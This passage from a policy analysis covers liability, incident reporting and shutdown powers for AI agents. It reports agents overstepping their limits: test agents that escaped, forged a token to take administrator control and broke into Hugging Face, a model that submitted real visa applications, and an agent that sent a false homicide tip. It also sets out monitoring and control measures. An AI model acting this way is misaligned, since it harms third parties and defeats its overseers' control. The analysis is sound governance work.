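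Lawmakers could instead divide liability according to how much control each party had. In Case A, a court might assign half of the $30,000 loss ($15,000) to the supplier for the access it gave, 30% ($9,000) to the model host for letting the request through, and 20% ($6,000) to the customer for its weak login. This matches the facts much better, but expert witnesses could easily cost more than the amount in dispute. If the supplier went bankrupt, the customer would also bear the supplier's $15,000 share, unless the law let it collect the whole $24,000 from the host.

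Standard presumptions would make it easier to share responsibility. The law could presume that deployers answer for the access they grant, model hosts for requests that their own published safeguards should have blocked, and cloud providers for agents they leave running after a credible complaint. A company could still try to prove otherwise. This seems to be the best available rule for actions that no one told the agent to take, like the one in Case A, although it requires each company to keep logs.

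Cloud providers would want something in return, so a third rule would protect them from claims if they met specified duties. The EU's Digital Services Act is one precedent. Under the Act, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores, as long as the company removes it quickly after learning about it. For agents, the duties might be to verify certain customers, keep connection records and respond to complaints within a day.

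Such protection only changes behaviour if the provider would otherwise risk having to pay. American cloud providers currently face little risk from agents they know nothing about, so a law that protected them without first creating a liability would benefit them without changing what they do. Protection could also make providers too quick to switch off customers. If a provider loses almost nothing by switching off a customer but could lose its protection by ignoring a complaint, a competitor could use a false report to shut down an honest business. To keep its protection, a provider should therefore have to make at least a brief check and give the customer a chance to reply.

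### Insurance and licences

Large developers, model hosts and cloud providers can pay most claims. Small deployers often can't, and their existing insurance may not cover them, because since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general business policies. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without a practical way to insure against it would discourage people from using agents at all.

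Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money and make riskier deployers pay more. If one invoice agent in 500 caused a $30,000 loss each year, the average cost would be $60 per agent, and a premium of perhaps $100 would cover it. But nobody knows whether the rate is one in 500 or one in 50,000, so early premiums would partly be guesses. A flaw in one popular model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week, and insurers rely on most customers not claiming at once. It would probably be easier for model hosts to insure all their customers' agents and add the cost to the price of each token, much as car rental companies include basic cover.

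Licensing would let a regulator check deployers before any harm occurs and take away their permission afterwards. That could suit companies that run agents to break into clients' networks for security testing, or that let agents move large sums of other people's money. It would be excessive for a firm that uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. Criminals wouldn't apply for a licence, so licensing would mainly affect careless professionals.

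### When the deployer is hidden, innocent or gone

In Case B, the criminal is clearly liable, since he intended the fraud and using an agent gives him no defence. But nobody can find him, and no rule about deployers will help the pensioners with that. The open-weight model's developer is a poor substitute, since it can't see or stop what he does. The cloud provider could fairly pay for losses that occur after the first good complaint, but not for earlier ones. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used an agent.

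Liability in Case C depends on how the law defines a deployer. The thieves are liable if the deployer is whoever starts the agent, but if it is whoever holds the account, the architects are liable even though they were attacked themselves. Contracts already tend to hold the account holder responsible. AWS's customer agreement, for example, makes customers responsible for what happens under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. A fairer rule would make liability depend on whether the architects had protected their login in ordinary ways, such as with a second code, and whether the provider had ignored obvious signs of a takeover. If neither was at fault, the companies that the thieves attacked would have nobody to sue. A fund could compensate them, as Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate people hurt by untraceable drivers.

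The programmer in Case D is easy to identify and was probably careless, since few people would think it reasonable to leave an agent emailing strangers for two years without reading the replies. But most recipients have lost only a few minutes, so hardly anyone would sue. If the project was a hobby, she isn't a deployer under the EU AI Act. Compulsory insurance might do more than the threat of a lawsuit, because a yearly bill would remind her to switch off the forgotten agent, provided she didn't pay it automatically.

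## Reporting incidents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. Before anyone can sue over an agent's actions or prevent a repeat, somebody has to notice what the agent did and tell the people affected. Incident-reporting rules require disclosure, usually to a government office and by a deadline.

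Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish the duty to report incidents from information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A reporting duty applies only when something triggers it, so its scope depends largely on how the rule defines an incident.

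### What counts as an incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), all US agencies, published definitions for AI agents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Following it is voluntary. The NSA gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, and CISA helps civilian organisations defend theirs.

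US law defines a cybersecurity incident as, roughly, an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. The agencies add two terms for agents. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, breaching limits that its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

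A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, and a control incident originates from an AI system, so one event can be both. When the plumbing supplier's agent in Case A logs in to the customer's purchasing system with the old password, the supplier could report a control incident and the customer a cybersecurity incident.

Other control incidents involve no attack on a computer, such as when an agent makes a payment or moves a machine without permission. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic model that filed visa applications. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it.

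The limits can be "explicit or implicit", which matters for small deployers. The supplier never wrote a rule against using other firms' passwords, but most people would say an instruction to chase invoices implies one. A press release from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the definition does, as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on it might not report an agent that took over one of the company's own servers.

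The agencies consider an agent that obeys a prompt injection to be following instructions, even though they came from an attacker, so they don't count the injected actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They apply the same rule to a model that someone deliberately built to misbehave. There is a good case for this, because after a hijacking investigators need to find the attacker and block the route they used, which ordinary cybersecurity reports already cover. If nobody told the agent to act, the problem lies in the model, the task or the agent's permissions, and the developer may need to train the model differently. Mixing the two kinds of incident in the records would make it hard to see whether models were getting better at staying within their limits.

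But operators often won't know which kind of event has occurred. In Case A, someone would have to check every email the agent had read, and a 24-hour deadline could pass before they finished. A reporting form should therefore let an operator describe what the agent did and fill in the cause later.

The definition also leaves out most of the agents that cause harm. The criminal's agent in Case B and the thieves' agent in Case C do what their deployers want, and the forgotten agent in Case D is still following its original instructions. NIST may cover more of these cases when it updates its main incident-response guide. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

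### The ten practices

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to deployers. Under Practices 1 and 2, which cover preparation, operators should give an agent only the access it needs, limit its network connections to an approved list and build a fast way to stop it. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They should also score incidents by severity, run drills, bring in outside auditors and open a channel for outsiders to report an agent.

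Practices 3 and 4 deal with detection. Operators should monitor the model, the harness, the machine and the network, and keep agents away from the monitoring software and its logs. They can also plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent gets somewhere it shouldn't be. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies warn against relying only on AI to monitor other AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the labs rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is so much data to sift through, so following this advice would be a real change for them.

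If something goes wrong, practices 5 and 6 call for preserving the evidence, including the model's files and any actions the controls blocked, and for shutting down the affected agents and pausing similar ones. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. Under practice 7, operators should not restart until they have rebuilt from clean copies and confirmed that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

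The last three practices, as summarised by National Law Review, cover reporting. Practice 8 is to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't its final target. In the Hugging Face case, this would include a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, because the agents used that customer's application as a relay. Operators should also give the security staff of affected organisations timelines and transcripts so they can check their own systems for what the agents did.

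Practice 9 is to notify the government. Operators should first meet any legal duties to report to CISA or the police, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to the specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why. CISA's ordinary form is less suited to that. The version released on 9 November asks about malware, hacking techniques and insider threats, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Operators could use those questions to report how agents entered Hugging Face, but not that the agents went there to learn how to trick an exam scorer.

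The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that Practice 10 is to tell the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

The White House had already asked for more than this. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to report any incident involving their models "immediately" and to repair the damage without delay, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. It is also interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), which the agencies' definition of a control incident mostly leaves out. The demand is not a law, and "immediately" could be counted from the moment an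 agent acts, the first alert or the day a manager understands what happened.

### What the law requires

Most binding duties to report AI incidents apply to the developers of the largest models. General cybersecurity laws cover many more organisations, but they mostly require the victim of an attack to report it.

| Law and position in December 2026 | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient |
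|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, in force | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
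| EU AI Act rules for high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Providers; deployers must alert the provider and the authority | The same kinds of harm, caused by a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety body in urgent cases |
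| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another safety body in urgent cases |
| Illinois's SB 315, reporting from January 2028 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
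| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA), rule not yet final | Companies in 16 critical sectors, with exceptions for many small ones | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours after a payment | CISA |
| EU's NIS2 directive, in force | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors, including cloud providers | Significant incident affecting the firm's own services | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month | National authority or response team |
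| India's CERT-In directions, in force | Companies, data centres and internet service providers | Listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours | CERT-In |
| California's data breach law, in force | Businesses that hold residents' personal data | Breach of that data | 30 days | The residents affected |

California's SB 53 is the only state law in force that makes developers report AI incidents to a government office. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it (SB 53, text reproduced by CounselStack). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March, and its shorter reporting deadline is one of the main differences from California's law (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (The Paypers, *New York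 RAISE Act*, 2026).

Parts of the Illinois law take effect in January 2027, but incident reporting starts a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. Bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would create a federal duty to report AI incidents, but none has passed.

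California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than the agencies' definition of a control incident. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's files without permission, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
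- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

If an agent breaks into a company and injures nobody, the break-in can qualify only under the last item or, if the damage is enormous, the second. New York's amended law uses much the same definition.

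CISA's rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would apply to many ordinary companies, but it was still awaiting White House review in November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, defence contractors with security clearance must report a cyber incident to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must file a public notice within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. Every state also has a law on breaches of personal data, and California this year added a 30-day deadline for alerting consumers, according to The Legal 500's *California Data Breach Notice Law Requires Consumer Alerts Within 30 Days* (2026).

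In Case A, quite possibly nobody would have to report anything. The supplier trains no models. The model's developer might be subject to SB 53, but nobody was hurt. The customer would have a duty only if it were large enough, worked in a listed sector or lost personal data. In Cases B and C, the cloud provider's own systems still work as they should, so cyber reporting laws such as NIS2 generally wouldn't require it to report an agent run by a customer. In Case D, nobody knows there is anything to report.

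### When the deadlines would have run for Hugging Face

OpenAI has published enough dates to calculate when each reporting deadline would have fallen if counted from each warning sign. The table assumes the event was reportable, which is doubtful for most rows.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
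| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to test agents that were using the software server as a message board and a route into the network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which had lasted from 11 to 13 July | 19 July | – | – |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in a cyber test | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
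| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Under SB 53, OpenAI probably had nothing to report in May, June or early July. Nobody was hurt, and the agents had set up the message board with a shared login that OpenAI had given them. In late June, an agent used a forged access token to become an administrator, which could count as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. But OpenAI could argue that this didn't show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. It could make the same argument about the break-in itself, though the argument would be weaker.

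The EU code fits better because it names cyberattacks. OpenAI has signed it, and based on the dates above, a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI could still dispute whether the code applies, since most of the activity came from a prototype it never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved.

All three early signs would meet the agencies' October definitions. The unauthorised internet access in May was at least a near-miss and probably a control incident, and the takeover of the server was clearly a control incident. If a binding 72-hour rule had used these definitions, a report on the events of 5 July would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. Three days is not much time for an official to read a report and respond, but a report on the events of 27 June would have left 11 days.

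A duty to report might have done more good inside OpenAI. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance after the second alert. The company restarted the tests on 7 July. If the staff had needed to decide whether to notify a regulator, they would probably have asked someone more senior. For this to work, the reporting deadline has to run from when any responder establishes the basic facts. SB 53 counts from the discovery of the incident, so a company could argue that it had discovered only some strange network traffic.

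OpenAI also found the connection to Hugging Face partly by luck. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face's investigators had come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. An office that had received both companies' evidence could have matched the two.

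*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers set out their reasons for thinking a powerful model safe before releasing it. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident. The developer would have 24 hours to tell a government agency, which could coordinate emergency containment and demand the information it needed to investigate. The proposal requires these claims only before public release, so it would have to be extended to internal testing to cover OpenAI's prototype. With that change, if OpenAI had claimed that its test agents couldn't reach the internet, the access it saw in May would have triggered a report.

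### Finding out late

Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before Anthropic knew about the false homicide tip. A Claude model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have saved only days, because it would have started when Anthropic detected the tip.

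The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) puts the delay at 72 days in the Philadelphia case and 84 days in an Australian case. Parnes argues that the agencies' guidance leaves victims exposed. Practice 8 asks operators to notify victims, but it is voluntary, so victims can't insist on it, and operators can't notify anyone about an event they haven't noticed.

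A rule that requires developers to report incidents also needs to require them to look for incidents. It could require a weekly search of the records of test agents with internet access for forms, messages and logins that reached real organisations. Developers could automate much of this, since a submission to a police website is easier to recognise than a bad intention. A deployer with six employees couldn't search as thoroughly, but the company hosting its model could run the same check on the deployer's requests, within the privacy terms the deployer had agreed to.

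### Candour and liability

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors want the same information. A more honest report may therefore put the company that wrote it at greater legal risk.

The National Law Review article advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege can keep parts of them out of court. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked in support of its lawyers. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and the state has since sued. Lawyers at other labs will have noticed that figure, whatever part it played in the decision to sue.

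*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its context, such as a prompt injection; and its reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. Brief public statements are a poor substitute for these records. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain an agent's reasoning or browsing history, because both can reveal private or commercial information. Companies will usually share such records only if the recipient can keep them confidential.

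Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, unless the event was a crime or an accident. NASA doesn't license pilots, so they aren't reporting themselves to the regulator that could punish them.

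CIRCIA gives companies some protection when they report incidents. Litigants can't use a company's report to CISA as evidence, and regulators usually can't punish the company based on information they obtained only from that report. The original logs and emails aren't protected. SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues that the protections should follow a report to every federal agency that receives it. Otherwise, a company that trusts CISA might still withhold details because it worries about who else would see them.

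State AI laws give limited protection to companies that report incidents. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from the state's lawyers. In New York, the office that receives a report may pass it to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

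Protecting incident reports could shield companies by making it harder for victims to prove negligence. Developers already hold most of the evidence in a negligence case, and a company might label everything it wrote about an incident as part of its report. The law can limit this by protecting only the report, not the logs, transcripts and messages behind it, and by requiring a separate notice to each victim. A company should also lose the protection if it reports late or deliberately leaves out something important. Under these rules, the customer in Case A could still get the supplier's log and prove that the agent had used the old password.

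Reports of near-misses deserve stronger protection than reports of actual harm, because there is usually no victim who needs them as evidence. They may also be the most useful reports, since they show recurring weaknesses before one of them causes harm. According to Hoefer, *Improving frontier AI incident reporting regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to report near-misses.

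Officials could easily receive more near-miss reports than they could read. Johnson reports that many of the AI companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as work still to be done. Until those scores exist, a sensible rule might require individual reports of events that reach an outside organisation or give an agent administrator control, and a monthly summary of the rest.

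The public should learn about incidents too, but not always immediately. OpenAI told the maker of its software server about one flaw on 6 July. If it had published the details that day, criminals could have used them to attack other companies running the same software. Victims and the software's maker should hear first, and the public should get an account once a fix is available or a set period has passed.

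California's Office of Emergency Services must submit its first annual report to the legislature on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and New York's annual reports begin in 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy and that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The narrow definition of an incident makes this harder, and the first report could contain very few incidents from a year in which several labs' agents broke into real companies.

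### What a cloud provider could report

A developer that hosts its own model can report what the agent read and how it reasoned, but the cloud provider holds the records of the customer's payments, login addresses and traffic. The provider can also check whether the same card or login was used to rent other machines. The developer may have no way of knowing about those machines if copies of the agent on them use a different key or an open-weight model.

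In the Hugging Face case, Modal could have examined when its customer's application started contacting unfamiliar services. OpenAI's transcripts show what the agents tried to do there, but Modal was better placed to check whether they had reached its other customers. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform.

In Case B, only the provider could report on the machine. Its report could give the police the login addresses, the prepaid card details, and the time each message left the server. The provider could also save a copy of the disk before closing the account. The copy would probably contain the criminal's instructions and his list of targets. The police could read it with a warrant, and the provider wouldn't need to read it. If the provider simply deleted the server, as it might after an ordinary spam complaint, it would destroy that evidence.

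Preserving evidence matters more for agents than for most software. Participants at the NIST workshop in May warned that an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several services, and they wanted stronger contract terms on which supplier must notify whom.

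Providers should have to report an incident when a victim makes a credible complaint, when a model host tracing one of its agents sends a request, or when they shut down a machine for attacking others. If they had to report every server that looked suspicious, most of the alarms would be false. In Case C, the provider would report the connections that the thieves' agent made from the architects' account, so that the companies it connected to could check whether it had got in.

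## Powers to stop an agent and the public bodies that would hold them

In Case C, the cloud provider's report warns other companies about the thieves' agent but does not stop it. Shutting the agent down could mean ending the running instance, revoking its credentials, suspending the architects' account or withdrawing the model from everyone who uses it. Different people can take each of these steps, and each step interrupts a different amount of lawful work.

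### Four ways to shut an agent down

| Act | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one running agent | The deployer, or the cloud provider by stopping the machine | Seconds to minutes | Anything else on that machine |
| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued each one, such as the model host or email service | Minutes, though open sessions may last for hours | Other agents and programs that share the key |
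| Suspend the account | The cloud provider or model host | Minutes, once someone has decided | Everything the customer keeps there |
| Withdraw the model | The developer or host; nobody, for an open-weight model | Probably hours | Every customer's work with that model |

Ending a single agent does the least damage, but operators often run software under a second program that restarts it after a crash, so the agent can be running again within seconds. A cloud provider usually has to stop the whole machine. It can also cut the machine's network connection and leave the disk untouched, which stops the agent from reaching anyone and preserves the evidence.

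An agent may hold a dozen credentials from a dozen companies. Revoking the key to its model is usually the most effective way to stop it. Changing a password may not stop an agent that has already signed in. An AWS command-line session, for example, can last 12 hours, and the agent might carry on until somebody also ends the session.

Only a model's developer and the companies that host it can withdraw it, and in June 2026 the US government made a developer do so.

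### The order against Anthropic in June

Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, days after launching them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access. The ban covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that the company cut off all its customers because it could not easily restrict use by nationality.

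The government was apparently concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

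So the government can already get a hosted model withdrawn very quickly, at least when the developer cooperates. But although export law let it bar only foreigners from using the models, American customers lost access too. Anthropic could have complied more narrowly if it had verified its customers' nationalities, which is an argument for identity checks that their supporters rarely make.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

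Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US Congress on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would require certain companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Homeland Security secretary would write the rules through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving its users to an earlier version.

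If the secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, he could order a company to use any of these means in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's files and records and tell users about the order as far as practicable. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system hiding what it does from its monitors, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The last category has no minimum level of harm and covers any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

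*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and to the June order, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill's text fits neither event well. The June order followed the discovery of a weakness in a safeguard, but the bill lets the secretary give an order only after a listed incident, and such a weakness is not listed. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack escaped during an internal cyber test, as The Next Web notes. The government could argue that agents attacking a real company were no longer in a test, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But a company resisting an order would have a respectable argument that the exclusion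 applied. Congress could fix this by saying that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on the same day. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, receive incident reports and license private assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations.

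The largest developers would have to hire one of these assessors. The requirement would cover any developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Assessors would see unredacted records, interview staff and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, but could not stop anything itself.

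The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. The bill defines a catastrophic risk by the same thresholds for deaths, serious injuries and damage as California's SB 53. The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and in a real emergency could issue it without warning the developer.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
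|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland Security secretary, through CISA | Commerce secretary |
| Trigger | A covered incident that has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Companies covered | Those that offer AI systems costing over $100 million in computing to develop, and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
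| Appeal to the official | Within 48 hours; answer within five days | Within 10 days; answer within 30 |
| Appeal to a court | Within 60 days of the order | Once there is a final order |
| How long it lasts | No limit given | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Highest civil penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates protect companies, because the secretary would need fresh evidence to renew an order. But a provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days, which is a long time for a company whose income comes from one model. Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. The secretary would also decide the first appeal against his own order, or choose the hearing officer. A judge could review an emergency order within a week without delaying it, if the order stayed in force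 during the review.

### After the November elections

Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January unless Congress passes them first. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto, so any bill needs either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

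Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch Act in the new Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package of AI bills might reach a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

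Since then the bill's two authors have come to disagree about its text, and the emergency powers could also change. The July text would stop states from adding their own duties for developers on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that she may go ahead without him.

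### Whether the bills bind cloud providers

Neither bill applies to a company merely because it rents out servers. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a large AI system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would probably qualify for the models they host, if they earn enough from them. When a customer installs an open-weight model on a rented machine, the customer operates it, so the bill doesn't cover the cloud provider. The bill also doesn't seem to cover a developer that only publishes a model's files, though the secretary could revise the definitions.

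An order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer continue. It would bind Google Cloud if it concerned a Google model, and AWS if AWS kept selling another developer's suspended model. The order would also cover modified versions, such as a model that somebody has trained further. But a provider that rents a server to the criminal in Case B isn't working with the model's developer, so the order would not require it to shut down his server.

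### What a stop order to a cloud provider would need

Cloud providers can already close accounts under their own terms of service, and that is enough in most abuse cases. An order from a public body would be useful when a provider ignores complaints, worries that its customer will sue, or hosts one of several copies of an agent that have to go offline together.

The official asking for the order should have to show what the machine did, such as which addresses it attacked and when, with confirmation from at least one victim. Requiring proof that the software was an AI agent would serve little purpose, because an ordinary program that attacks a hospital is just as urgent to stop, and a criminal would deny that a model was involved.

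How sure the official needs to be depends on what the order would do. Suppose a server is harmful with probability *p*, stopping it would save victims $10,000, and stopping it wrongly would cost an honest customer *L* dollars. Acting is worthwhile on average if *p* × 10,000 exceeds (1 − *p*) × *L*. If blocking the server's outgoing connections for six hours would cost an honest firm $2,000, the order is worthwhile once *p* is above one in six. If suspending the firm's whole account would cost $50,000, *p* has to be above five in six. These amounts are invented, but with other amounts too, officials should be able to block connections on fairly modest evidence and should need much more before they suspend an account.

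The customer also needs a way to object. Both bills let the company that receives an order appeal it, but not the customers who lose service. A cloud provider has little reason to spend money defending a customer who pays $20 a month. The customer should therefore be told what happened, unless that would help a suspect escape, and the order should lapse after perhaps three days unless a judge confirms it. The government should pay for losses from orders that it obtained carelessly.

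This can go wrong even with a judge involved. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded an American court to give it control of 22 web addresses belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to control infected computers. The court acted before No-IP could reply. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error cut off many legitimate customers, about 1.8 million by No-IP's count. The companies settled within days, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly taken part in the crime.

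### What happened after other takedowns

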